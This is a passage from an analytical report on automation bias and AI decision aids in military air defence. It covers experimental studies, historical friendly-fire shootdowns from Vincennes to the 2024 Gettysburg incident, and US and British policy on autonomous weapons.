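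The cadets' results show how large this problem could be. They had 516 easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in about half of them, the study counted 229 of those 258 rounds as aversion. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, their first answers would have been wrong in only about 60 of the 258. The cadet and the AI would then have agreed in most of the 229, so the figures can't show how common distrust was.

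Kahn and colleagues set time limits for the first identification but don't state whether people also had a limit when deciding what to do with the advice. They had no untimed group for comparison, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice after a rushed first look, but not whether the rush made them more likely to accept it.

People also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, like the officer who enters a provisional identity before the software shows its own. If a console displays "hostile" immediately, the officer has no earlier answer to defend, so automation bias could be more common than it was in this experiment.

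### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared people's use of AI advice with and without time pressure. The study is medical, but it addresses a question the West Point experiment left open. The participants were 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience.

Each expert looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers used a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

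One type of DNA test requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an answer as right if it was on the correct side of 25%. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert had been right unaided but then followed the AI to an answer on the wrong side.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
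| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right answers overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned answers | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate completely. The countdown didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, but the resulting errors were larger on average.

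The evidence for larger errors is weak, because it comes from only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. If the cases were independent, the difference of 8.4 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so chance could explain it. The true rates could also differ by about 4 percentage points in either direction, so the equal counts don't prove that time pressure had no effect on how often such cases occurred.

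The increase in the weight given to the AI is better supported, because it was statistically significant. Near a firing threshold, even a small increase could change the decision without any new evidence. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 58% chance that a track is hostile, the software puts it at 90%, and the crew should fire above 75%. A weight of 0.48 gives a revised estimate of about 73%, so the officer holds fire, while a weight of 0.54 gives just over 75%, so the officer fires. Air defence officers may not give AI the same weight as pathologists do.

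The study also shows that average accuracy can be misleading. AI advice reduced the average error. But in the 67 cases where experts crossed the 25% line to agree with it, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. An air defence aid could similarly improve most of a crew's estimates while leading to more wrong decisions about whether to fire.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more, so a confident operator hasn't necessarily checked the advice.

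All the experts did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with AI. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of cases they have to get through, not by a countdown. They cite two earlier studies with conflicting results: when time was short, people relied more on automation in one and less in the other. Air defence crews may not respond in the same way as pathologists.

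### Wrong advice inside a closing decision window

The DASH trials put military operators under time pressure, but their published results don't include how often people accepted a bad recommendation. The West Point study counted such mistakes among students looking at pictures, and the pathology study compared medical experts under two time conditions. None of these studies, nor the TADMUS trial, measured how accurately an air defence crew decides when the advice is wrong, time is running out and the threat is real.

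A simulator could reproduce all of this except the real threat. Researchers could give serving crews windows of 15 seconds, 55 seconds and four minutes, and include some tracks that the software identifies wrongly. They could record shots at harmless aircraft, missed attackers, and the evidence crews looked at before firing. This would show whether crews use the time that AI saves to make a radio call or just fire earlier. Some crews could enter their own identification before seeing the software's, to test whether this reduces automation bias in the shorter windows.

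These experiments are hard to design because the advice has to be wrong often enough to measure how crews respond, but rarely enough for them to trust it. If crews accepted wrong advice 8% of the time when they had plenty of time and 16% when they didn't, researchers would need about 255 cases of wrong advice in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software that is wrong half the time would produce that many cases in 510 tracks per condition. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would require 5,100 tracks per condition, or 51 crews handling 100 tracks each. Testing the two conditions with separate crews would take 102 crews.

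Experiments therefore take far fewer resources when the software is often wrong, but crews may soon notice and stop trusting it. The results could then underestimate how readily crews would accept a rare mistake from a reliable system. Researchers could use fewer crews by having each one work under both conditions, though the crews would still need to see many correct recommendations between the wrong ones.

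Even a good simulator can't make a crew believe that a missile may kill them. Combat recordings could help, especially if they show when the software's recommendation appeared, what the crew checked and when they fired. But in combat, researchers can't control which recommendations are wrong or replay the same attack with more time to decide. Investigators also tend to look most closely at engagements that killed the wrong people, so they may miss many errors that crews caught in time.

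## What mistaken engagements show about each arrangement

Investigators' reports on mistaken engagements are the most detailed record of how people decide when they believe they are under attack, though they cover shots that hit the wrong target far more than shots a crew decided not to take. Seven cases between 1988 and 2026 include both human decisions and automatic fire. They can be compared by who or what decided, how much time there was, what the machine showed, what people believed, and whether another arrangement would have helped.

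### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later, the captain ordered his crew to fire two missiles at the airliner. The missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily at about 380 knots inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian code. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and speeding up.

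The error seems to have begun when one operator saw a single military code on his display. He had left the electronic query aimed at the airfield while the airliner flew away from it, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A second operator then reported that the airliner was descending, which the recordings don't show. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they already expect.

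The airliner climbed to about 13,500 feet in a little over seven minutes, or roughly 300 feet every ten seconds, so its height should have been easy to check. But the large screens in front of the captain didn't show height, so somebody had to read successive numbers off a smaller display, remember them and compare them during a gun battle.

The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew sensibly used some of that time to send radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, so its failure to reply was little evidence of its intentions. The captain of the frigate Sides, which was nearby and tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

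Fogarty's report said that if the captain had relied only on data from his combat system, he might not have fired. That is a good argument for the kind of assistance the Navy later tried in TADMUS, which plotted an aircraft's height over time. An automatic rule might also have prevented the mistake. The illustrative rule used earlier permits fire only at targets below 500 metres flying at 250 metres per second or more, and the airliner was at about 4,000 metres, flying at less than 200 metres per second. But that rule is meant for sea-skimming missiles and does not distinguish an airliner from an F-14, so it would not have permitted fire at a real F-14 at the same height and speed either.

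### Ukraine International Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iranian air defence crews were expecting American retaliation because Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier. A Revolutionary Guards battery near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it took off, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's civil aviation investigators blamed the crew's failure to realign the radar properly after the battery had moved, which left the radar's bearings wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the battery but appeared on the display to the west-south-west. The operator reported the target, but his message never reached the coordination centre. He received no reply and fired without the order his procedures required. According to the investigators' timeline, less than a minute passed between detection and the first launch. A Guards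 commander had earlier said that the operator took the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

These accounts come from a state investigating its own armed forces. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but it thought the official explanation left out a great deal. The team concluded that better command and control would probably have prevented the operator's mistakes.

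The misaligned radar doesn't fully explain the mistake. Rotating the radar picture by 107 degrees changes an aircraft's bearing and course, but not its speed, its height or whether it is climbing. An airliner soon after take-off is climbing, and usually flies much more slowly than a cruise missile. Even with the radar misaligned, software that displayed the aircraft's speed and climb might have made the operator doubt his first impression, but software that relied mainly on direction would have repeated the error. The most helpful measures would have been a link to the airport's departures and closing the airspace, which Iran had not done.

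### USS Gettysburg and the carrier's own jets

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. According to Marine Corps Times, it fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time). The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

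The jets were returning from operations against the Houthis in Yemen, who had answered American strikes that evening with drones and cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship's crew took the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. Several systems that could have corrected the mistake had problems that night:

- The friend-or-foe equipment had failed repeatedly, and the people on watch didn't know it was faulty.
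- Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening.
- The crew had reduced the ship's own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch had taken over in the combat information centre while the jets were flying back. The cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown".

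A crew that doesn't know its friend-or-foe system is broken is worse off than a crew without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a track has a 10% chance of being hostile, enemies never reply to the query, and friendly jets fail to reply 5% of the time. If the system works, silence raises the chance that the track is hostile to 69%. If the system is broken, no replies get through, so silence is not evidence and the chance stays at 10%. A crew that wrongly believes the system is working will therefore treat a probable friend as a probable enemy. Marine Corps Times reports that the investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working, along with distractions.

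Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to speak up forcefully enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, and judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

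The events after the first launch support this criticism. The strike group's lawyer noticed the blue symbols of friendly aircraft on a track that others had labelled an enemy missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Washington Times reported that the second missile "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone on the cruiser aborted it. But the second jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out and the missile then explode in the water, so the miss is weak evidence that anyone vetoed the shot in time.

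The group had also practised little together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, according to TWZ. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training among the main causes. Involving 11 people in a decision helps little if they don't know the other ships' plans or are reluctant to contradict the captain.

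Software could have warned the new watch that friend-or-foe replies had stopped arriving from all aircraft, which suggests a fault in the ship's equipment. It could also have compared the tracks' speeds with those of a cruise missile, since a jet slows down before it lands on a carrier. The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted and omits the speeds the crew saw, so it isn't clear how obvious the difference was.

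Automatic fire would have been a poor remedy. A rule that treats a missing friend-or-foe reply as suspicious would have been open to the same error, and a senior officer told TWZ that the problem with friend-or-foe software was "across the board", not just on cruisers. If the rule had set a low minimum speed for targets, several ships could have made the same mistake.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

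Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members survived. It says Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, but does not explain what caused the mistake.

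The most likely explanation for the loss of the three US F-15s is that a Kuwaiti pilot decided to fire, but officials have not confirmed this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer thought a ground battery was the leading explanation. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that one pilot launched all three missiles. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, says Reuters could not verify the Journal's account.

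Nobody has said publicly what the pilot's display showed, what controllers told him or how long he had to decide, which are the details that matter most for comparing arrangements. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query the other aircraft electronically and, if they get no friendly reply, identify it by sight. He found the incident "perplexing", because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It isn't known whether the American jets had their transponders on.

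The investigation's findings were still not public in the autumn. Valduga (2026) wrote in late September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that the reasons for the misidentification remained unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but doesn't explain why.

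Fear of missing an attack may have influenced the decision to fire, though this is a guess. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American service members at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that no sensor had detected the drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Kuwaiti forces as "on edge" afterwards.

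### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries killed three aircrew in two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that its track met the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The criteria were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered missiles from all over the world. The jet returned no reply to the battery's electronic query, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery's crew also had poor links to the wider air defence network because some of their communications equipment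 had not arrived.

According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for their own radar, which gave them a strong reason not to wait.

Accounts differ on whether this shot was automatic. The British inquiry describes a crew that considered the track and launched, which suggests AI-assisted command. Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders changed the procedure so that batteries "could remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing at once. That implies they were already using automatic mode, but it doesn't prove that this battery fired in it. Hawley's 2007 report attributes both shootdowns to automation bias, which would fit either a crew that accepted a recommendation or one that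 failed to stop an automatic launch. The Tornado's loss is therefore poor evidence for choosing one arrangement over the other.

The second case is clearer. After the Tornado was shot down, units put their launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system fired. On 2 April, a battery reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired. Hawley says the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

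The extra human step was meant to delay a launch but therefore caused one. A person formally controlled whether the launchers could fire, but he didn't understand that readying them would authorise a shot. A separate "fire" command would have avoided this confusion, but it might not have saved the pilot, because the display still showed a ballistic missile and the director might have approved a shot. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, though Hawley considers that judgment hindsight.

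Hawley's two accounts describe the data error differently. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 itself, and in 2017 that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. Both could be partly right if the system launched at a false track and the interceptor then found a real jet nearby, but neither account describes that step.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before these engagements had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not cover it. The crews' organisation instead encouraged them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

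### USS Jarrett's gun and USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards American and British ships. The battleship Missouri launched chaff to confuse the missiles. The Phalanx gun on the frigate Jarrett, in automatic target-acquisition mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit Missouri, two or three miles away. The US Defense Department later reported no injuries.

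No person chose this target. It was a cloud of friendly chaff, a decoy designed to look like a real target on radar, and it posed no threat. The Defense Department's brief account doesn't explain why the drifting cloud met the gun's conditions for firing. The incident does show that using chaff to gain time can be risky, because another ship's automatic weapon may react to it.

Requiring approval for each burst might have prevented the shot, if the operator knew where Missouri was and had seen it launch the chaff. But a real missile would have left only seconds for that check. A better safeguard would block the gun from firing toward friendly ships, which doesn't require a person to step in. However, the blocked sector has to move with the ships, and a missile could approach through it.

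### The seven cases compared

| Case | Who or what decided | Time to decide | What the machine showed | What people believed | Would another arrangement have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The ship's captain | About 3 min 40 s | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, plus one stray military code | An F-14 was descending towards the ship | Probably, if software had displayed the change in height |
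| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | A battery operator, without the required order | Under a minute | An aircraft on the wrong bearing | A cruise missile was coming | Possibly, if software had checked speed and climb or known about departures |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship's captain | Enough, according to investigators | Unknown tracks with no friendly reply | Houthi missiles were coming and friendly jets had landed | Possibly, if software had reported the equipment fault |
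| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a fighter pilot | Not public | Not public | Not public | Too little evidence |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew or automatic mode; accounts differ | About a minute | An anti-radiation missile | Their battery was the target | Possibly, with better links and time to wait |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot's automatic mode, after an order to ready launchers | Not public | A ballistic missile | Readying the launchers would not fire them | Possibly, if a person had to approve the shot |
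| Missouri, 1991 | Jarrett's automatic gun | Probably seconds | Chaff as a target | No person chose the target | Possibly, though a blocked firing sector would be more reliable |

At least three of these cases happened under human command, so keeping people in charge of identification doesn't prevent serious mistakes. The table has no clear case of AI-assisted command, unless the crew that shot down the Tornado approved a recommendation. This is little evidence that AI assistance is safe, because seven cases chosen for being well known can't show how often each arrangement fails, and it is often hard to tell from older accounts whether a crew formed its own view or accepted the machine's output.

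### Five different causes

Wrong data mattered most in the Patriot cases, where crews saw a friendly jet classified as a missile, or a missile that didn't exist. Flight 752 also involved wrong data, but other measurements on the track should have raised doubts. Gettysburg's crew lacked replies that a working system would have supplied. Catching these errors requires a second source of evidence, whoever makes the final decision.

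The Vincennes shootdown is the clearest case of misread data. The ship's systems measured the aircraft's height and speed accurately, but crew members reported different figures. Software is well suited to catching this kind of mistake. It might still have displayed the stray military code, so the officer would have needed to notice that the code conflicted with the flight path.

Most of the cases involved poor communication, but of different kinds. The Iranian operator's message didn't arrive, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had bad communication links. The order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown did arrive, but it had an effect its sender didn't intend. Aboard Gettysburg, people in the same room and the same strike group had useful information but didn't get the captain to use it. A faster data link would help with the first two problems, but not much with the others.

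A crew's expectations can be hard to distinguish from reasonable inference. According to Fogarty's report, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges in the month before the Vincennes shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A crew familiar with those figures might reasonably expect the next aircraft it challenged to be military. But ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so the figures don't describe all the traffic overhead. Any such expectation should also have weakened as the airliner kept climbing.

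Lack of time was most serious for the Tornado's crew and perhaps for the Iranian operator. It explains less about the Gettysburg case, where investigators found that there was enough time, or the Vincennes case, where ten seconds was enough to see a change in height. Time pressure may still have affected how people used the minutes they had.

In the airliner and Tornado cases, the crews misidentified the aircraft and therefore also misjudged how long they could safely wait. They had a minute or less only if the approaching object was a missile. The airliner would have flown past, and the Tornado would have landed. The crews had no easy way to discover their mistake, since waiting would have been dangerous if the object was a missile. But the mistake is a good reason to ask, before concluding that a faster decision was necessary, what evidence would have arrived during the next ten or twenty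 seconds.

### Engagements, opportunities and correct decisions

The total number of Patriot engagements in 2003 is unusually clear. According to Hawley, US units carried out 11, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistaken. That rate is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If each had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

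The 18% also depends on how often the enemy attacked. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles and Patriot had engaged 90 of them, the same two shootdowns would have been 2 of 92 engagements, or 2%. Patriot would have looked much safer despite killing the same number of friendly crew.

The risk to a pilot is better measured per friendly flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. This rate is also imperfect, because many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. It doesn't contradict the 18%, which is the share of Patriot engagements that were mistakes.

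The Red Sea figures are less complete. Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. That figure counts attacks, not American engagements, and some attacks may have needed several interceptors and others none, so dividing Gettysburg's two mistaken shots by 200 would not give an error rate.

In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said that its ships had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles, the type that Gettysburg used, in the Red Sea fighting. Two out of 120 is about 1.7%, less than a tenth of Patriot's 18%.

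These figures don't show that human command is ten times safer. The 120 figure counts missiles rather than engagements, and a ship may fire two at one target. The ships also faced different threats from those Patriot faced, and the number of friendly flights within their reach is not public. Both Gettysburg shots came from one misunderstanding, so they aren't independent errors, and the three missiles over Kuwait may also have come from a single misunderstanding. A fair comparison would count mistakes among similar aircraft under similar conditions. It would also include attackers that each arrangement let through, such as the drone that hit Port Shuaiba, which a count of mistaken shots leaves out.

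The number of mistakes is uncertain too. The US military's first statement about Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down, according to Task & Purpose. The public learned from the investigation a year later that a missile from the ship had narrowly missed a second jet and that the ship had tracked a third. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, none of which ended in a shootdown. If a missile misses or someone stops the launch, the mistake may never become public.

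Correct decisions to hold fire are even harder to count. None of the 150 radio challenges before the Vincennes shootdown led US ships to shoot down an aircraft, which suggests that restraint was normal. But most of those aircraft probably gave the crews little reason to fire, so the number of difficult decisions was probably well below 150.

A correct shot can also come from weak evidence. During the attack in which Jarrett's gun hit Missouri, the British destroyer Gloucester shot down one of the Silkworms. The officer responsible had little time to decide whether the radar contact was a missile or a returning American A-6 aircraft, and at first he could not explain how he knew. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, later suggested that the missile's lower height made it appear on radar farther from the coast than an aircraft would have. If the contact had been an A-6,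 investigators would probably have described the same quick decision as a failure to identify the target.

The third Super Hornet near Gettysburg is a closer comparison. The same ship tracked it on the same night, with the same faulty equipment, but didn't fire. The published accounts don't explain why. Somebody may have recognised the aircraft, the radio call may have arrived in time, or the aircraft may never have come close enough to seem dangerous. An investigation would help show which checks work if it explained that decision as fully as the two shots.

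## Who holds the authority and who answers for mistakes

Investigators blamed Gettysburg's captain for ordering his ship to fire at two friendly jets. Nobody chose to fire at the friendly battleship Missouri when Jarrett's gun locked on to a cloud of chaff and hit it. Someone had put the gun in automatic mode, and other people had decided years earlier what it would treat as a target.

### Where each arrangement puts the authority

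Under human command, the officer who orders a shot, such as a ship's captain or tactical action officer, has the authority over it. Superiors write the rules of engagement and set the weapons control status, and they answer for those orders. The officer on watch judges the track and can later explain what they saw and why they fired.

An officer who commands with AI assistance keeps the same formal authority, but other people have already influenced the decision. An engineer chose the cut-off at which the screen labels a track "hostile", and someone on the staff decided how much a fuel depot matters compared with a radar. If the software ranks the most dangerous track fifteenth and the officer has time to check only three, it would be unfair to blame the officer alone for missing it. Investigators would need a record of what was on the screen and when, because the raw radar data wouldn't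 show what the officer had a chance to notice.

Preauthorised defence spreads authority over several people, some of whom may be asleep or ashore when the weapon fires.

| Person | What they decide | A mistake they could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How the system classifies tracks | Leaving a known fault in place without warning users |
| Officer who writes the rule | The speed, height and other conditions | Conditions that fit aircraft in a nearby airline corridor |
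| Commander who approves it | Where crews may use it | Approving it without a test against local traffic |
| Captain who switches it on | When it starts and stops | Leaving it on while friendly jets return |
| Supervisor | Whether to stop a shot | Ignoring a friendly pilot's radio call when there was time to act |

When Patriot shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, the tactical director had given the order that let the launchers fire. But tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, and the crews' organisation had taught them to trust the system. Punishing the director would have left both problems in place, so it matters to look beyond the person who gave the order.

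In a worse case, everyone listed in the table does a reasonable job and the system still kills a friendly pilot. Commanders can't rule this out, but they can make one officer sign for each rule, with its area, time limit and known weaknesses written down. That officer then has a strong reason to ask awkward questions before the system goes live.

### Judging a target before it appears

Supporters of preauthorised defence say that a commander who authorises fire in advance is still deciding to use force. Officers often authorise fire at targets they haven't seen. A commander who sets the status to weapons free has decided that units may shoot at unknown aircraft, before anyone knows which aircraft will come. If a captain switches on an automatic gun for 20 minutes after hearing that missiles are on their way, and the gun destroys one of them, the captain has chosen that target about as deliberately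 as the situation allowed.

The opposing answer is that judging a particular target means weighing the evidence about it. Nobody did this for the damaged friendly jet in the earlier example. The officers who wrote the five conditions never considered a pilot with a dead transponder and a dead radio. The comparison with a weapons-free order is also limited, because a soldier who receives that order can still notice something odd and hold fire.

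Both answers are right about some cases. A rule written beforehand is a judgment about a class of objects, and it works as a judgment about one object only if the members of the class are alike in the ways that matter. Officers could check this by replaying old recordings. Suppose a rule would have triggered fire on 200 tracks, and experienced officers who examine the tracks one by one, without a time limit, would have fired at 199 of them. The rule is then a good substitute for their judgment. If they would have fired at only 150, it is not, however carefully it was written. Even the first result is reliable only for the kinds of traffic in the recordings, which can't cover surprises.

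### US Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on this question is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It divides weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, identify and rank targets and time the shot.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
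- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Under the directive, AI-assisted command counts as semi-autonomous, while Patriot or Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous, normally of the supervised kind. The directive's term "specific target group" means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general class or type of target. Officers who authorise fire at anything fast, low and silent have described a class, so the directive treats the machine as selecting the target.

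The best-known sentence in the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a legal commentary from July 2026, reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the situation. The requirement does not call for a person to approve each shot, and its mention of commanders as well as operators leaves room for judgment exercised before the attack.

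Because the standard is vague, it is adaptable but hard to fail. Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A system must complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Patriot's controls in the 2003 F/A-18 case would probably not have met that requirement.

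Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts supervised systems used for local defence of crewed ships, crewed vehicles and staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment and not people. A related exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous craft.

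The exemption is sensible in outline, since it covers roughly the situations where the case for preauthorised defence is strongest, but some of its terms are loose. The directive doesn't define "time-critical" in seconds. A fast sea-skimming missile that leaves 2 seconds to respond clearly qualifies, whereas a lone drone that leaves 7 minutes probably shouldn't. The exemption also depends on the system's intended use, but a battery meant to stop missiles may still hit a crewed jet that looks like one.

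Supervision is the hardest term to apply. Stopping a gun after one burst may prevent unacceptable damage if the target is a friendly drone, but if it is an airliner, the supervisor has to step in before the first missile hits. A system meets the definition if its designers provided the ability to intervene, whether or not a real crew could use it during the kind of attack the Navy or Army bought the system to counter.

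Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic tests and a legal review, and their operators need training. A commander can't use one outside the exempt purposes without specific approval. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to software that disconnects a hospital's computers.

A Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, which does not mean never engaging. The directive does not set a number, so somebody has to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

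### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the directive's 2023 rules may or may not have changed.

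The memorandum describes what the president wanted only in general terms. The Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes its call for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A new directive could keep or loosen the present rules on human judgment and still satisfy that phrase, provided a commander remains in charge.

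NSPM-11 is clearer about companies. Mondaq reports that it calls for contract terms that prevent suppliers from blocking, disabling or materially altering an AI system on which the government relies. This followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that it allow any lawful use. For air defence, there is a good case for denying suppliers the ability to turn off a ship's software during an attack. But a supplier may learn of a dangerous fault before crews do, so it also needs a quick way to warn them.

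Just Security calls for narrower definitions, and one of its examples also applies to drone raids. A commander approves an attack on a particular formation of tanks, which then scatters before the weapons arrive. It is unclear whether the weapons are allowed to search for individual tanks nearby, and whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike. Similarly, an officer might approve fire at a group of 20 drones, which then splits up and mixes with friendly ones. The officer selected the group, but as it disperses the software has to work out which drones belonged to it, and at some point the software is in effect selecting targets.

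### British policy and the UN talks

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase can be interpreted as broadly as the American one, but the ministry is unusually open about what it allows. It says that a ship may need defences that fire at hypersonic weapons faster than a person could react, and that people can control a system by setting its limits beforehand.

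The two governments therefore take much the same position on the fastest missiles and differ more in procedure. The American directive defines categories and names the officials who must approve each new weapon, which gives outsiders specific requirements to check. The British wording avoids arguments about categories but makes it harder to tell when someone has broken the policy.

International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Just Security traces them from 2013, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, asked a group of experts to study the subject. A formal group of government experts followed in 2016 and was still discussing draft text in 2025. The United Nations had set 2026 as its target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but by July 2026 states had not agreed on one, partly because they disagree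 about how to define these weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up an agreement. The General Assembly can't write binding law, but in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations.

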